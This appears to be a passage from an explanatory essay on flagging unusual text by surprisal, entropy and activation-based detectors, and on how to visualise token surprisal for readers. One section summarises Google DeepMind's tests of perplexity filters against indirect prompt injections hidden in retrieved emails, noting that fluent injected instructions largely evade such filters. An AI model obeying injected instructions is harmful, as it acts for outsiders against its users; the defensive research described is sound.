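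Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.64 for summaries and 0.72 for translations. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of acceptable answers. A translation has to follow its source closely, so high uncertainty suggests a problem. An article has many good summaries, so a model can be uncertain about the wording of an ordinary one. This reasonably explains the averages, but not the result for legal texts, where translation perplexity was also worse than guessing.

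### How context makes repeated oddities predictable

Unfamiliar text can also become less surprising as the model processes it. Each token's surprisal depends on all the preceding tokens, so a peculiarity becomes easier to predict when the text repeats it. If a writer ends every sentence with "marmalade", the word is very surprising the first time but not the tenth.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that a predictor combines two explanations of the text. Under the first, the text is ordinary and "marmalade" has a probability of 1 in 4,096 at the end of a sentence. Under the second, the writer nearly always ends sentences that way, and the probability is 0.9. The predictor starts with a weight of only 0.001 on the second explanation and updates the weights after each sentence by Bayes' rule:

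| Occurrence | Weight on the habit beforehand | Probability of "marmalade" | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 9.8 |
| Second | 0.787 | 0.708 | 0.5 |
| Third | above 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.15 |

Ten occurrences have a total surprisal of about 11.5 bits. Without any adaptation they would have 120. For any predictor of this kind, the total has an upper limit:

total surprisal ≤ −log₂(starting weight) + total surprisal under the habit

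The first term, 10 bits here, is added only once, however long the text is. A language model doesn't literally keep a weighted list of explanations, but repeated strings, such as a web address that appears a second time, affect its predictions in a similar way.

Subtracting the entropy doesn't restore the signal. Suppose that, under the habit, the remaining 10% of the probability is spread evenly over 4,096 other words. The entropy is then about 1.7 bits, so by the third occurrence "marmalade" has an excess of −1.5 bits. After ten such sentences, an ordinary last word in the next sentence would have a surprisal of about 15 bits. A detector may therefore flag the beginning of an odd passage and the return to normal text but nothing in between.

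Scoring each passage without the text before it would prevent earlier passages from making later ones predictable, but repetition within a passage could still lower its surprisal. It would also remove useful context, so every passage would begin with the high surprisal typical of the start of a text. An operator could score each passage with and without the preceding text and look for large differences, though this requires extra forward passes.

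### Gibberish and readable attacks on Gemini

Tests of perplexity filters in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* show the same weakness in a security setting. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in material an assistant will retrieve, such as an email. Google DeepMind generated these instructions with several automated methods. One produces strings of unrelated tokens, and two others produce ordinary sentences.

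With windows of 20 tokens, the best length the researchers tried, the filter caught 81% of the gibberish attacks without flagging any of the harmless emails, and about 90% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It performed poorly on readable attacks because, according to the paper, they do not significantly raise perplexity. The paper gives no detection rate for them.

Google DeepMind later tested the filter with Gemini 2.0 at a false positive rate of 1%, which it considers high. The most successful attack still worked in more than 90% of the tests. Attackers can write fluent inputs, like the human-written jailbreaks that perplexity filters missed in 2023. However, detectors that add up small shifts have had some success with readable machine-generated suffixes.

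Training an assistant to resist injected instructions can make a surprisal filter less useful. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of these instructions and then generated new attacks against it. In two scenarios without a filter, gibberish attacks succeeded in 4.2% and 0% of tests, while readable attacks succeeded in 41% to 95%. For that model, a filter would mainly have caught the gibberish attacks, which were already likely to fail.

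### Detectors that read internal activations

At every layer, before it produces any probabilities, a language model computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations or embeddings, which carry information about the token's meaning and context. Two texts can have the same surprisal but very different activations, so a detector that uses activations can recognise an unfamiliar subject even in fluent text.

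An established method averages the activations of all the tokens in a text into a single point. It measures how far this point is from the average for normal texts using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal texts vary little. Hofmann and colleagues point out that averaging can hide an anomaly, as it does with perplexity.

They illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In normal texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In abnormal texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The tokens average about (0, 0) in both kinds of text, so the distance between the averages can't separate them.

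Their own method, AP-OOD, gives the tokens unequal weights. It learns a set of directions in the space of activations. For a direction w and tokens with activations z₁ to z_S, it computes

pooled value = Σ aₜ (w · zₜ), where aₜ = exp(β w · zₜ) / Σ exp(β w · zₛ)

Tokens that point in the direction w get the most weight, and β controls how strongly the weighting favours them. The method computes the same value for the pooled tokens of all normal texts and squares the difference between the two values. The text's distance from normal is the sum of these squares over all directions.

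With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two tokens of a normal text have products of 2 and −2. Their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled value is 1.93. Both tokens of an abnormal text have a product of 0, so the pooled value is 0. The abnormal text's squared distance from the normal pooled value is about 3.7, compared with 0 for a normal text. If β were 0, all tokens would have equal weight and the two kinds of text would again be indistinguishable.

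AP-OOD improved the results for summaries. Using the input's activations, it had an AUROC of 0.97 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 0.69 for the Mahalanobis distance. If each detector's threshold were set to wrongly flag 5% of normal articles, AP-OOD would miss 13% of the unfamiliar ones and the Mahalanobis distance would miss 92%.

The advantage was less clear for Pythia-160M, where perplexity and AP-OOD scored the same inputs. The last two columns again assume a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal texts:

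| Unfamiliar texts | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, AP-OOD | Missed by perplexity | Missed by AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.65 | 0.88 | 73% | 88% |
| Annual reports | 0.48 | 0.68 | 87% | 91% |
| Long Covid articles | 0.90 | 0.92 | 69% | 40% |
| Clinical records | 0.86 | 0.86 | 65% | 57% |
| Tweets | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3% | 2% |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.87 | 59% | 56% |

AP-OOD ranked the 4chan posts and annual reports much better overall, but it missed more of them at this threshold. Three older methods that use the same activations had average AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.69, below perplexity's. Using activations therefore doesn't guarantee a better detector, and how a method combines them matters a great deal.

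Training on examples of abnormal text can improve detection further. With 10,000 web texts as examples of abnormal input for the summariser, AP-OOD's average miss rate on the four unfamiliar sets fell from 4.7% to 0.1%. In translation, similar examples raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.88 but lowered it on legal texts from 0.63 to 0.60. The examples affect the detector's boundary between normal and abnormal text, so they can make detection worse if the real inputs are different. Even in the version trained without such examples, they were used to choose the settings.

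These detectors need access to the model's internals, which customers of closed services usually don't have. They also need a large sample of normal texts. Hofmann and colleagues used 100,000 each for the summary and translation tests. The detector must also be refitted whenever the model changes. Choosing the normal sample is harder for a large chatbot, because its training data is often secret and comes from several stages. Hofmann and colleagues leave such models to future work.

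AP-OOD adds little computing time. For a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens, it took 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 for the Mahalanobis distance and 28 for the part of PEGASUS that reads the input. Writing the summaries took about 35 seconds, so rejecting unfamiliar inputs before this step could save far more time than the detector uses.

AP-OOD's scores are harder to explain than surprisal values. Hofmann and colleagues plotted the weight AP-OOD gave each token in several summaries of unfamiliar texts, and found it difficult to trace a summary's high score to any one token or small group of tokens. Each surprisal value belongs to one token, so a program can print it next to that token even when the average for the whole text looks normal.

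## Ways of showing surprisal in the text itself

The simplest way to show surprisal is a list of words with a number next to each. Fischer, Fankhauser and Teich, in *Visualization of Corpus Frequencies at Text Level*, give such a list for one short sentence:

| Word | It | grows | in | dry | ground | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal (bits) | 5.55 | 8.26 | 1.67 | 4.95 | 3.28 | 3.81 |

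A list of surprisal values is exact, but the reader has to match each value to its place in the sentence, which becomes tedious after a few lines. Colour, letter size or the height of a line can show the values on the text itself instead.

### Heat maps and the quantity behind the colour

A heat map colours the background of each token according to a quantity such as its surprisal. The text keeps its normal layout, and a reader can scan a page in seconds. The choice of quantity changes which tokens stand out.

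*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026), a tool for reading two chatbots' answers side by side, shades tokens according to their probability. Tokens above roughly 70% have no colour. Below that, the background changes from pale yellow through orange to deep red as the probability falls. In Berry's example, 174 of about 690 tokens fell below 70%, so about a quarter of the text was coloured even though the models had written it themselves. The same display would work for inputs.

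Probability is a poor choice of colour scale for finding odd tokens because their probabilities are all close to zero. Tokens with probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million are only 1% of the scale apart, so they get almost the same colour. Their surprisals are 6.6 and 19.9 bits, which are easy to tell apart on a surprisal scale.

GLTR (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), a tool that helps people recognise machine-written text, colours each word by its rank in the model's predictions instead of its surprisal. By default, a word is green if it was among the model's ten most probable choices, yellow if it was in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. Users can change these limits.

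Excess surprisal can be negative, so it needs a scale with a neutral colour at zero and a different colour on each side. Using the earlier invented examples, the four quantities would give these colours:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Rank (GLTR's colours) | Excess surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stove" after "She put the kettle on the" | none | faint | green | slightly below neutral |
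| the last of 256 almost equally likely names | deep red | strong | red | neutral |
| "hill" after "Once upon a" | deep red | strong | green | far above neutral |

Of these four, only excess surprisal marks "hill" as more anomalous than the harmless name. GLTR's second set of colours can also do this. It shows the token's probability divided by the probability of the model's first choice, which is another form of the gap measure described earlier.

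Rank works well for detecting generated text, which is GLTR's purpose. Gehrmann and colleagues compared 50 articles from each of three machine and three human sources. A classifier that used only the share of words in each colour band had an average AUROC of 0.87, while one that used average probability had 0.71. The human-written texts used words outside the model's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as the generated ones. Some red and purple words are normal in human writing, so a person screening inputs shouldn't treat each one as a warning.

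*Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2026) extends GLTR's design to help people write clearer official documents. It colours words in 16 steps on a scale like a thermal camera's, from blue for predictable to red for surprising. The steps are meant to show finer differences among the most predictable words than among the rest. This suits a tool for finding stock legal phrases, which language models predict easily but ordinary readers may struggle with. A tool for finding out-of-distribution inputs needs finer steps among the most surprising words instead.

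### Fixed and fitted colour scales

A heat map also needs a rule for which value gets the strongest colour. *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, an online demo of a base model, uses a fixed scale, so users can compare colours across texts. Predictable tokens are faint, and every token with a probability below 0.01 (a surprisal above 4.61 nats, or 6.64 bits) is bright red.

However, all values above the limit look the same. The digits of a random order number, at about 10 bits per token, would be as red as the tokens of the gibberish suffix in Fraser's simulation, which averaged 14.6 bits. A limit of 16 bits would separate them but make ordinary differences between 1 and 4 bits hard to see.

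Linus Lee, who posts as thesephist (2023), fitted the scale to each text instead. He built a visualiser for GPT-2 and used it in what Willison, in *A token-wise likelihood visualizer for GPT-2*, calls a video essay, in which the colour of each word shows how surprising the model finds it. Someone who had tried a similar project asked how he handled the huge range of likelihoods. Lee replied that he takes the mean and standard deviation of the text's log-probabilities and cuts off values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. He then spreads the remaining range over hues from 0 (red) to 150 (green). In terms of surprisal, his rule is roughly

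hue = 75 − 30 × (surprisal − mean) / standard deviation

with results below 0 or above 150 set to those limits. A token at the text's mean always has a hue of 75, a yellowish green.

This rule uses the colour range well in any text and needs no adjustment for a new model. But it removes the text's overall level of surprisal, so a normal text can look alarming. Suppose a standard licence agreement contains ten tokens, nine with a surprisal of 0.1 bits and one with 1.1 bits. The mean is 0.2 bits and the standard deviation is 0.3 bits. The last token is three standard deviations above the mean, so it turns fully red even though the model gave it a probability of 47%.

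Now add 12 bits to every token, which turns the agreement into something close to gibberish. The mean rises by 12 bits and the standard deviation stays the same, so none of the fitted colours change:

| Text | Surprisal (bits) | Fitted scale | Delphi demo's fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence agreement | nine tokens at 0.1 | yellowish green | almost no colour |
| Licence agreement | one token at 1.1 | red | faint |
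| Near-gibberish | nine tokens at 12.1 | yellowish green | bright red |
| Near-gibberish | one token at 13.1 | red | bright red |

The fitted scale hides differences in average surprisal between texts, which matter most for out-of-distribution inputs. Lee noticed that GPT-2 has much lower perplexity on source code than on other text, because indentation and punctuation are easy to predict. On his scale, code and prose have the same average colour, so a user can't see this difference from the colours.

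A tool can also set a fixed colour scale from a sample of normal inputs. For example, the strongest colour could begin at the surprisal that only 1% of normal tokens exceed. Colours would then be comparable between texts, as in the Delphi demo, and the limit would suit the scoring model and the service's own traffic. Whichever scale a tool uses, a small legend with a few values in bits helps prevent misreading.

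### Colour blindness and legible text

Roughly one in twelve men of northern European descent has difficulty telling some reds from greens. A green-to-red scale is a bad choice for them unless the colours also differ clearly in brightness. Linus Lee's colours all have the same saturation (60%) and the same nominal lightness (85%), so they differ almost only in hue. The contrast ratio used for web pages runs from 1 for equal brightness to 21 for black on white. It is about 1.3 between the red and green ends of Lee's scale, so both would print as similar light greys in black and white.

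GLTR's default colours also include green and red, which some colour-blind readers find hard to tell apart. Berry's scale from pale yellow to deep red is easier to follow because the colour gets darker as it gets redder. A single-colour scale from white to dark is safer still. For excess surprisal, blue and orange on either side of white would work better than green and red.

Dark backgrounds make black letters harder to read, which is a problem when the darkest tokens are the ones a reader most needs to inspect. Black text has a contrast ratio of about 13 on the red in Lee's scale, but only about 2 on a typical dark red. A tool can avoid this by stopping the scale at a medium shade or switching to white letters on dark backgrounds.

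### Exact values and alternatives in a tooltip

Readers can't get an exact value from a shade of red, so most of these tools add a tooltip, a small box that appears when the user points at a token. The Delphi demo's tooltip gives the token's surprisal, log-probability and probability. The tooltip by Gehrmann and colleagues includes the actual word's rank and the five words to which the model gave the highest probability at that position.

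The alternatives to a token often explain its colour better than the number does. If "somewhat" is red and the first alternative is "far", the reader can see that the model predicted "far". If a name is red and the alternatives are five other names, there is probably nothing wrong. *Llama-Annotate* (Schultheis and John, 2024) shows both token probabilities and alternatives, in a web version and a simpler terminal version. Schultheis and John suggest using it to check spelling in context, since the correct spelling may appear among the alternatives to a misspelt word.

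*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* objects that tooltips show values only one at a time, which makes it hard to compare a token with its neighbours. Goffin, Willett and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Placement and Design of Word-Scale Visualizations*, list the same disadvantage for small graphics that appear only on request. These graphics also don't work in print, but they leave the text uncluttered for people who only want to read it.

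Letting users keep a tooltip open solves part of the problem. Goffin and colleagues describe an earlier study of notes attached to web links, in which participants regularly used such a feature to compare notes. LLMbench lets users pin the probabilities for two tokens next to each other. Berry's example compares the 26th token of two answers to the same question. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose a token with a probability of 12% (a surprisal of 3.1 bits) where its entropy was 2.3 bits. GPT-4o chose one with a probability of 49% (1.0 bits) where its entropy was 1.6 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal at a position, so Gemini's token was more surprising than average and GPT-4o's was less.

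Goffin and colleagues show a similar design for a scanned document from the First World War. Text-recognition software had guessed each word, and a darker box over a word meant a less certain guess, so a historian could see which words to check. Pointing at a word opened a small bar chart of alternative readings to help the historian decide, and clicking a bar selected that reading.

### Comparing two models or two contexts

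A heat map can also show the difference in surprisal between two models. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes LMdiff as one tool that helps analysts compare models this way, by inspecting differences in individual tokens or whole examples across a dataset.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model in such a display would show which words make a request look in or out of scope. Suppose "suitcase" has a surprisal of 9 bits under a base model and 5 bits under an airline's fine-tuned version. The 4-bit difference might appear in blue. "Please", with 3 bits under both, would have no colour.

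A misspelling with 15 bits of surprisal under both models would have no colour either, so the display shares the likelihood ratio's weakness on misspelt spam and gibberish. A tool that lets users switch between the difference and one model's surprisal avoids this. If the two models split the text into different tokens, the program has to add up each model's values for each word before comparing them.

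The two sets of values can instead come from one model with two contexts. Schultheis and John mention that LLaMA-Annotate can be used this way to show how a different prompt changes the model's interpretation of a text. In the earlier example, "lentils" had a surprisal of 7 bits after a system prompt about cooking and 13 bits after one about airline bookings. A difference map would show 6 bits at "lentils" and leave most of the question blank.

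### Font size

Fischer and colleagues' tool for close reading of historical texts shows surprisal through font size as well as colour. Surprising words appear in larger letters, and words with low surprisal, such as "of" and "the", can also appear in a paler shade. Researchers have used the tool on the Royal Society Corpus, which covers more than 300 years of scientific writing.

In one example, pointing at the word "Arsenick" underlines all six of its occurrences and opens a box with its surprisal, 19.24 bits. The six values range from 13.9 to 20.84 bits and average 19.15. The word stayed surprising almost every time it appeared, which suggests that the scoring model made little use of earlier occurrences. A current language model would probably predict the later ones much better, so they would appear smaller.

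Large letters draw attention to rare words, but font size is a poor measure of surprisal. In the sentence about dry ground, "grows" has about five times the surprisal of "in". If font size were proportional to surprisal, the letters of "grows" would be about five times as tall and as wide, so they would each cover roughly 24 times the area. Long words also take up more space than short ones at any font size, and readers can easily mistake length for higher surprisal. Fraser finds text in this format hard to read and asks whether readers can tell if one word in a picture is twice as large as another or only 1.5 times. Changing the font sizes also moves words to other lines, so the same text looks different when another model scores it.

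### Sparklines under the text

Fraser's own design leaves the letters alone and draws a small line chart, or sparkline, below each line of text. It has three parts:

- The text appears in a monospace font, in which every character has the same width, with its original spaces.
- The sparkline has a constant height under each token. Short sloped segments connect it to the tokens on either side, so steep slopes mark large changes.
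- A row of grey dashes below the sparkline shows where each token starts and ends, and also serves as the zero line.

Fraser divides surprisal and entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size to make heights comparable. For GPT-2, a height of 1 corresponds to 15.6 bits. Entropy can't exceed this value, so its line stays below the text, but surprisal can exceed it and run into the letters above. Fraser accepts this overlap because it draws attention to extreme tokens.

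A program could draw one line of text like this, with y measured upwards from the zero line:

```
x = 0
for token in tokens_on_this_line:
    width = number_of_characters(token) * character_width
    height = strip_height * surprisal(token) / log2(vocabulary_size)
    left, right = x + gap, x + width - gap
    draw_dash(from = (left, 0), to = (right, 0))     # token boundary and zero line
    if token is not the first on this line:
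        draw_line(from = previous_end, to = (left, height))     # slope
    draw_line(from = (left, height), to = (right, height))      # flat part
    previous_end = (right, height)
    x = x + width
```

The gap leaves room for the slopes and has to be less than half a character wide, because a token can be a single character. If the first token has no surprisal value, it should have a dash but no line above it.

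The galaxy sentence shows how to read the result. Here are invented values for its second half, with the heights they would have in a strip 24 pixels high:

| Token | Surprisal (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Surprisal line (pixels) | Entropy line (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4 | 6 |
| a | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1 | 3 |
| galaxy | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2 | 4 |
| somewhat | 13.0 | 1.3 | 20 | 2 |
| far | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4 | 10 |
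| away | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1 | 2 |

The surprisal line stays close to the dashes under "in a galaxy", rises steeply to 20 pixels under "somewhat" and falls back under "far". A reader can find the odd word without knowing the scale.

The entropy line is low at "somewhat" because the model was almost certain that "far" would come next, which also explains the high surprisal of "somewhat". Many adjectives are possible after "somewhat", so at "far" the entropy line rises above the surprisal line, meaning that "far" was easier to predict than the average for its position. The gap between the lines is the excess surprisal (surprisal minus entropy), which is 11.7 bits for "somewhat" and −3.9 bits for "far".

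Fraser also draws the S₂ score as a single line, which is solid red for positive values and dashed blue for negative ones, with the negative values mirrored around the zero line. The dashes let readers distinguish the two without relying on colour. A heat map can't easily show surprisal and entropy at once, because each token has only one background.

However, this design gives long tokens larger shapes than short tokens of the same height, which can make the long tokens look more important. Counting the leading space, the flat part under "somewhat" spans nine characters, while the one under "a" spans two. The strips also double the length of the page if each is 24 pixels high and the lines of text are normally 24 pixels apart. The program has to recalculate the drawing whenever the text wraps differently.

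Smaller strips would save space but make the values harder to read. Goffin and colleagues describe an experiment by Heer and colleagues in which reducing a chart's height made people slower and less accurate at estimating the difference between two points. The researchers recommended a height of 24 pixels for line charts, at which one bit of surprisal under GPT-2 is only about 1.5 pixels. Large jumps are therefore easy to see in a sparkline, but small differences are not.

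### Evidence from research on perception

Fraser's case for sparklines rests on how accurately people judge heights, sizes and colours. The standard evidence is *Graphical perception* (1984), in which the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked the basic judgements people make when reading a graph by accuracy. They recommended designing graphs to rely on judgements as high in the ranking as possible. *CSE442 Perception*, a set of University of Washington course slides, gives the ranking from most to least accurate as position on a common scale, position on separate scales, length, slope, angle, area, volume and colour.

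By this order, sparklines should be the most accurate of the designs for comparing values, because tokens on the same line of text share a zero line and tokens on different lines have separate but identical scales. Readers judge font size mostly by area and a heat map by colour, which comes last. A later paper, *An experiment in graphical perception*, also ranked position first, followed by length, then angle and slope, with area last. It found that the distance between two objects affects how accurately people compare them, so even a sparkline may not help much in comparing two words at opposite ends of a page.

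A person looking for an odd passage has to notice it before they can judge how surprising it is, so an encoding should be noticeable as well as accurate. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and Seo found that length was among the most accurate encodings but only moderately noticeable, while area was the most noticeable but gave poor estimates. They caution that other features of the test images may partly explain why area was so noticeable.

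*Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques* (Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues, 2016) tested nine common techniques and found that a larger font worked best when each was used alone. In the first experiment, as described in Johnson's slides of the same name, 45 online participants had limited time to find 20 highlighted words among 673. Borders and coloured backgrounds also did well, while italics and wider letter spacing did poorly. Johnson suggests that larger letters stand out because they rise above the line and fill the white space.

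This is compatible with Fraser's criticism of font size, because participants only had to notice that a word was highlighted, not judge by how much, and the guidelines cover only yes-or-no features. They apply directly when a detector has already labelled each token as normal or odd, as Hu and colleagues' method does. Fraser's essay reproduces a picture of that method's output, with the request in solid green and the suffix in solid red. A yellow background on the suffix alone would draw at least as much attention to it, leave the request plain and work for colour-blind readers.

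Two further experiments tested combinations of highlighting techniques. In one, 30 participants looked for words highlighted in one way among words highlighted in another, and some pairs of techniques interfered with each other. In the other, 24 participants looked for words highlighted in both ways at once. Johnson lists a yellow background with either a larger font or bold type among the pairs that work well together. A tool could therefore show surprisal as a background colour and put the tokens flagged by a detector in bold.

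There is less evidence on whether added graphics disturb reading. *Exploring the Effect of Word-Scale Visualizations on Reading Behavior* gave participants sentences with and without small graphics, then asked questions about them. The placement of the graphics made little or no difference to reading performance. Participants remembered the information in the graphics more easily than the information in the text, which may both help and hinder someone who also has to understand the message. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024) compared plain text with highlights, icons and word-sized graphics. It found promising trends, but each of its two experiments had only 12 participants.

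None of these experiments used a continuous sparkline under every word. They give good reason to expect that colour is better for finding a suspicious passage and height is better for comparing the tokens in it, but a direct comparison of the two using surprisal values would be stronger evidence.

### Showing words instead of tokens

Readers think in words, so colouring parts of a word separately can be distracting. Černý and colleagues multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens, which is the same as adding their surprisals, and give the whole word one colour. A program that does this also needs the correction for leading spaces described earlier, or some surprisal will appear on the wrong word.

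Summing surprisal over each word changes the scale of a heat map. In the earlier example, the three tokens of the misspelling "tommorow" had 11, 6 and 3 bits. A heat map of tokens shows one strong patch followed by two weaker ones, while a heat map of words shows the whole word at 20 bits. Totals tend to rise with the number of tokens, so a colour limit chosen for single tokens would turn many long but ordinary words fully red. Averaging the tokens instead would give 6.7 bits and make the word look less odd than its first token.

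Showing the tokens separately helps someone debugging a prompt see how the tokeniser split the text and where the model's prediction first went wrong. A tool could colour each token and put a thin outline around the whole word. Fraser's dashes serve a similar purpose.

Fraser also drew sparklines for a weak model that predicts one character at a time. Surprisal and entropy were both high at word boundaries, much as the person in Shannon's experiment guessed badly at the beginnings of words. Surprisal also rose sharply inside the invented word "menoble".

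A token that holds only part of a character, as GPT-2's often do in Chinese text, can't be displayed on its own. A program has to add up the surprisals of such tokens and display at least one whole character at a time.

The first token's colour can also be misleading. In Černý and colleagues' example, a paragraph of official prose, only the first word was red, because nothing came before it. The Delphi demo avoids this by leaving the first token unscored.

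### Long documents

A heat map or sparkline works well for a paragraph, but a document of 10,000 tokens fills many screens. Readers can easily miss an odd passage of 20 tokens, even if it is brightly coloured.

One of LLMbench's several overviews, the pixel map, shows each token as a small square in the same colour as in the heat map. At five pixels a side, 10,000 tokens would fit into a square of 500 by 500 pixels. According to Berry, clusters of red squares indicate passages of sustained uncertainty. The map contains no words, so users have to return to the text to find out what a cluster means.

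A second overview is a sparkline of entropy for the whole text. Clicking the curve moves the cursor to that point. On a screen 1,000 pixels wide, a chart of 10,000 tokens has ten tokens per pixel, so the program has to combine them. As with windows, averaging hides single odd words, and taking the highest value makes every ordinary name stand out. LLMbench's chart shows entropy, so a token like "somewhat", where surprisal was high and entropy low, would not stand out. A tool for screening inputs should also plot surprisal.

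The Delphi demo draws the cumulative log-probability instead. The curve falls steadily through ordinary text and more steeply through an odd passage. This works well for a short text, but the scale of a long one can hide short odd passages. If 10,000 tokens average 4 bits each, a chart 300 pixels high has to fit 40,000 bits, or about 133 bits per pixel. A 20-token passage with 8 extra bits per token adds 160 bits, barely more than one pixel. Subtracting the text's average from each token's log-probability before summing removes the steady slope and makes the same passage much easier to see.

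LLMbench also has a rotatable 3D surface that peaks at high-entropy tokens, with labels on the five highest peaks. Peaks at the front can hide those behind them, and perspective makes heights harder to compare, so the flat charts are probably better for finding odd passages.

With buttons that jump to the next candidate, readers don't have to search the text. In LLMbench, one button steps through tokens with a probability below 70%, and another steps through those with the highest entropy. In Berry's example, the second button's count, 399, equals the number of tokens in Gemini's answer, so it appears to rank every token rather than select a few. A tool for screening long inputs would need a stricter rule, such as the windows or labels described earlier, so that each jump leads to a passage worth reading.

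Reif and colleagues provide some evidence for combining an overview with the text, though they studied sets of chatbot answers rather than surprisal. They ran three experiments with 40 to 47 participants each. A graph that merged the answers helped people judge how varied the answers were, while a plain list was better for questions about details. Participants preferred to have both.

### Choosing a design

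The best display depends on what the reader is trying to find out:

| Task | Suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spot unusual words in a short text | Heat map of surprisal with a fixed scale | Values above the limit look the same |
| Look for patterns within one text | Heat map with a scale fitted to that text | Makes some tokens red even in very predictable text |
| Compare a token with its neighbours | Sparkline under the text | Takes up space between the lines |
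| Check whether a surprising token was in an unpredictable place | Sparklines of surprisal and entropy, or a heat map of excess surprisal | Harder to explain to a new user |
| Find out what the model expected | Tooltip with alternatives | Shows one position at a time |
| Judge whether a machine wrote the text | GLTR's rank colours and summary charts | Ignores how far apart the probabilities are |
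| Find words that fit one model or context better than another | Heat map of the difference in surprisal | Hides words that both predict badly |
| Show which tokens a detector flagged | Yellow background or border | Gives no sense of degree |
| Find an odd passage in a long document | Pixel map with buttons that jump to the text | Shows no words until the user follows a link |
| Print the result or avoid relying on colour | Sparkline with solid and dashed lines | Small differences are hard to see |

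## What people find with annotated text

Colour can draw a reader's attention to an improbable word, but the reader still has to decide what the word means. In experiments, annotation helped most when improbable words bore directly on the question readers had to answer. In one study where they didn't, people agreed with a chatbot more often but were no more accurate.

### Recognising machine-written text

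Gehrmann and colleagues tested GLTR, which colours words by rank, with 35 students from a university course on language processing. Under a 90-second limit, the students judged which of five plain texts were real, then did the same for five coloured ones. Each round had two *New York Times* articles, two texts by GPT-2 and one by Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s system for writing sports and election reports.

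The students' accuracy rose from 54.2% without colours to 72.3% with them. Machines wrote three of every five texts, so a student who called every text machine-written would have scored 60%, better than the students did without colours. The students trusted 56% of the texts overall and 69% of the Heliograf reports when they had no colours.

The study can't show how much of the gain came from the colours. Every student used GLTR in the second round, after a short tutorial with an annotated example, so practice and the tutorial may have helped too. Different students saw the same texts in different rounds, so the second round is unlikely to have had easier texts.

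The colours also led students to look more closely at the wording. They noticed, for example, that a generated story kept repeating a man's name where a human writer would have used "he". A reader can check this without using the model's probabilities.

### Highlights in program code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct code written by OpenAI's Codex. Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three tasks. One piece of code had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens Codex had given the lowest probabilities, and one had highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to edit.

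To predict these edits, the researchers gave the same code to nine other programmers, six per task, and chose the tokens that at least four of the six changed. Both methods highlighted about the same number of characters in total.

| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
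| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Changes to the same tokens without highlights | – | 23.2% | 46.5% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens had no measurable benefit over plain code. Programmers worked significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones, but the speed advantage of edit-based highlights over plain code was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed were not significant.

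The probability-based highlights often fell on correct code at points with many possible continuations, such as a new variable name or the start of a loop. They also missed obvious errors, such as the keyword "end", which doesn't exist in Python. "end" had a high probability, possibly because the code before it had already begun to follow another language's syntax.

However, this was a weak test of highlighting surprising tokens, because the threshold was a probability of 0.694, a surprisal of only 0.53 bits. Codex had written the code itself, so most tokens were probable, and a lower probability threshold would have left little to highlight. The edit-based highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code. They show how useful good highlights might be, but no tool could produce them this way for a new text.

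Even accurate highlights may encourage people to stop checking too soon. In one task, the only edit-based highlight was on a "0". Deleting the "0" made the code pass every test but left an error in a rare case. Three of the nine programmers with that highlight submitted code with this error, a similar share to the other groups. These three took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for those who made the same mistake without highlights. The groups are too small to show whether the highlight made people stop checking sooner.

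### Highlights in a chatbot's answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were wrong. One group of 48 saw plain answers, and another saw a heat map that marked less probable words in darker red. Participants could also search the web or follow links in the answers.

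People with the heat map agreed with the chatbot 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those with plain text. They agreed more often with both right and wrong answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly, at 64.8% with the heat map and 65.7% without it.

The researchers suggest that the word-level colours reassured participants. This is plausible, because a model can give high probabilities to the words of a wrong answer, so that little of it appears in red. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

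A third group had a diagram showing the chatbot's stated confidence in each step of its argument. These participants were less likely to open links or search the web, perhaps because they treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

Highlights based on something other than probability can help. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions faster when highlights marked the supporting facts. The paper cites Ramírez and colleagues (2019), who found that good highlights reduced the time people needed but poor ones made them less accurate.

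### What carries over to unfamiliar inputs

Apart from the newspaper articles in the GLTR test, the annotated texts in these experiments were model output. Participants never had to find an out-of-distribution passage in an input, and no experiment tested a sparkline of surprisal, so the results are only indirect evidence for either use.

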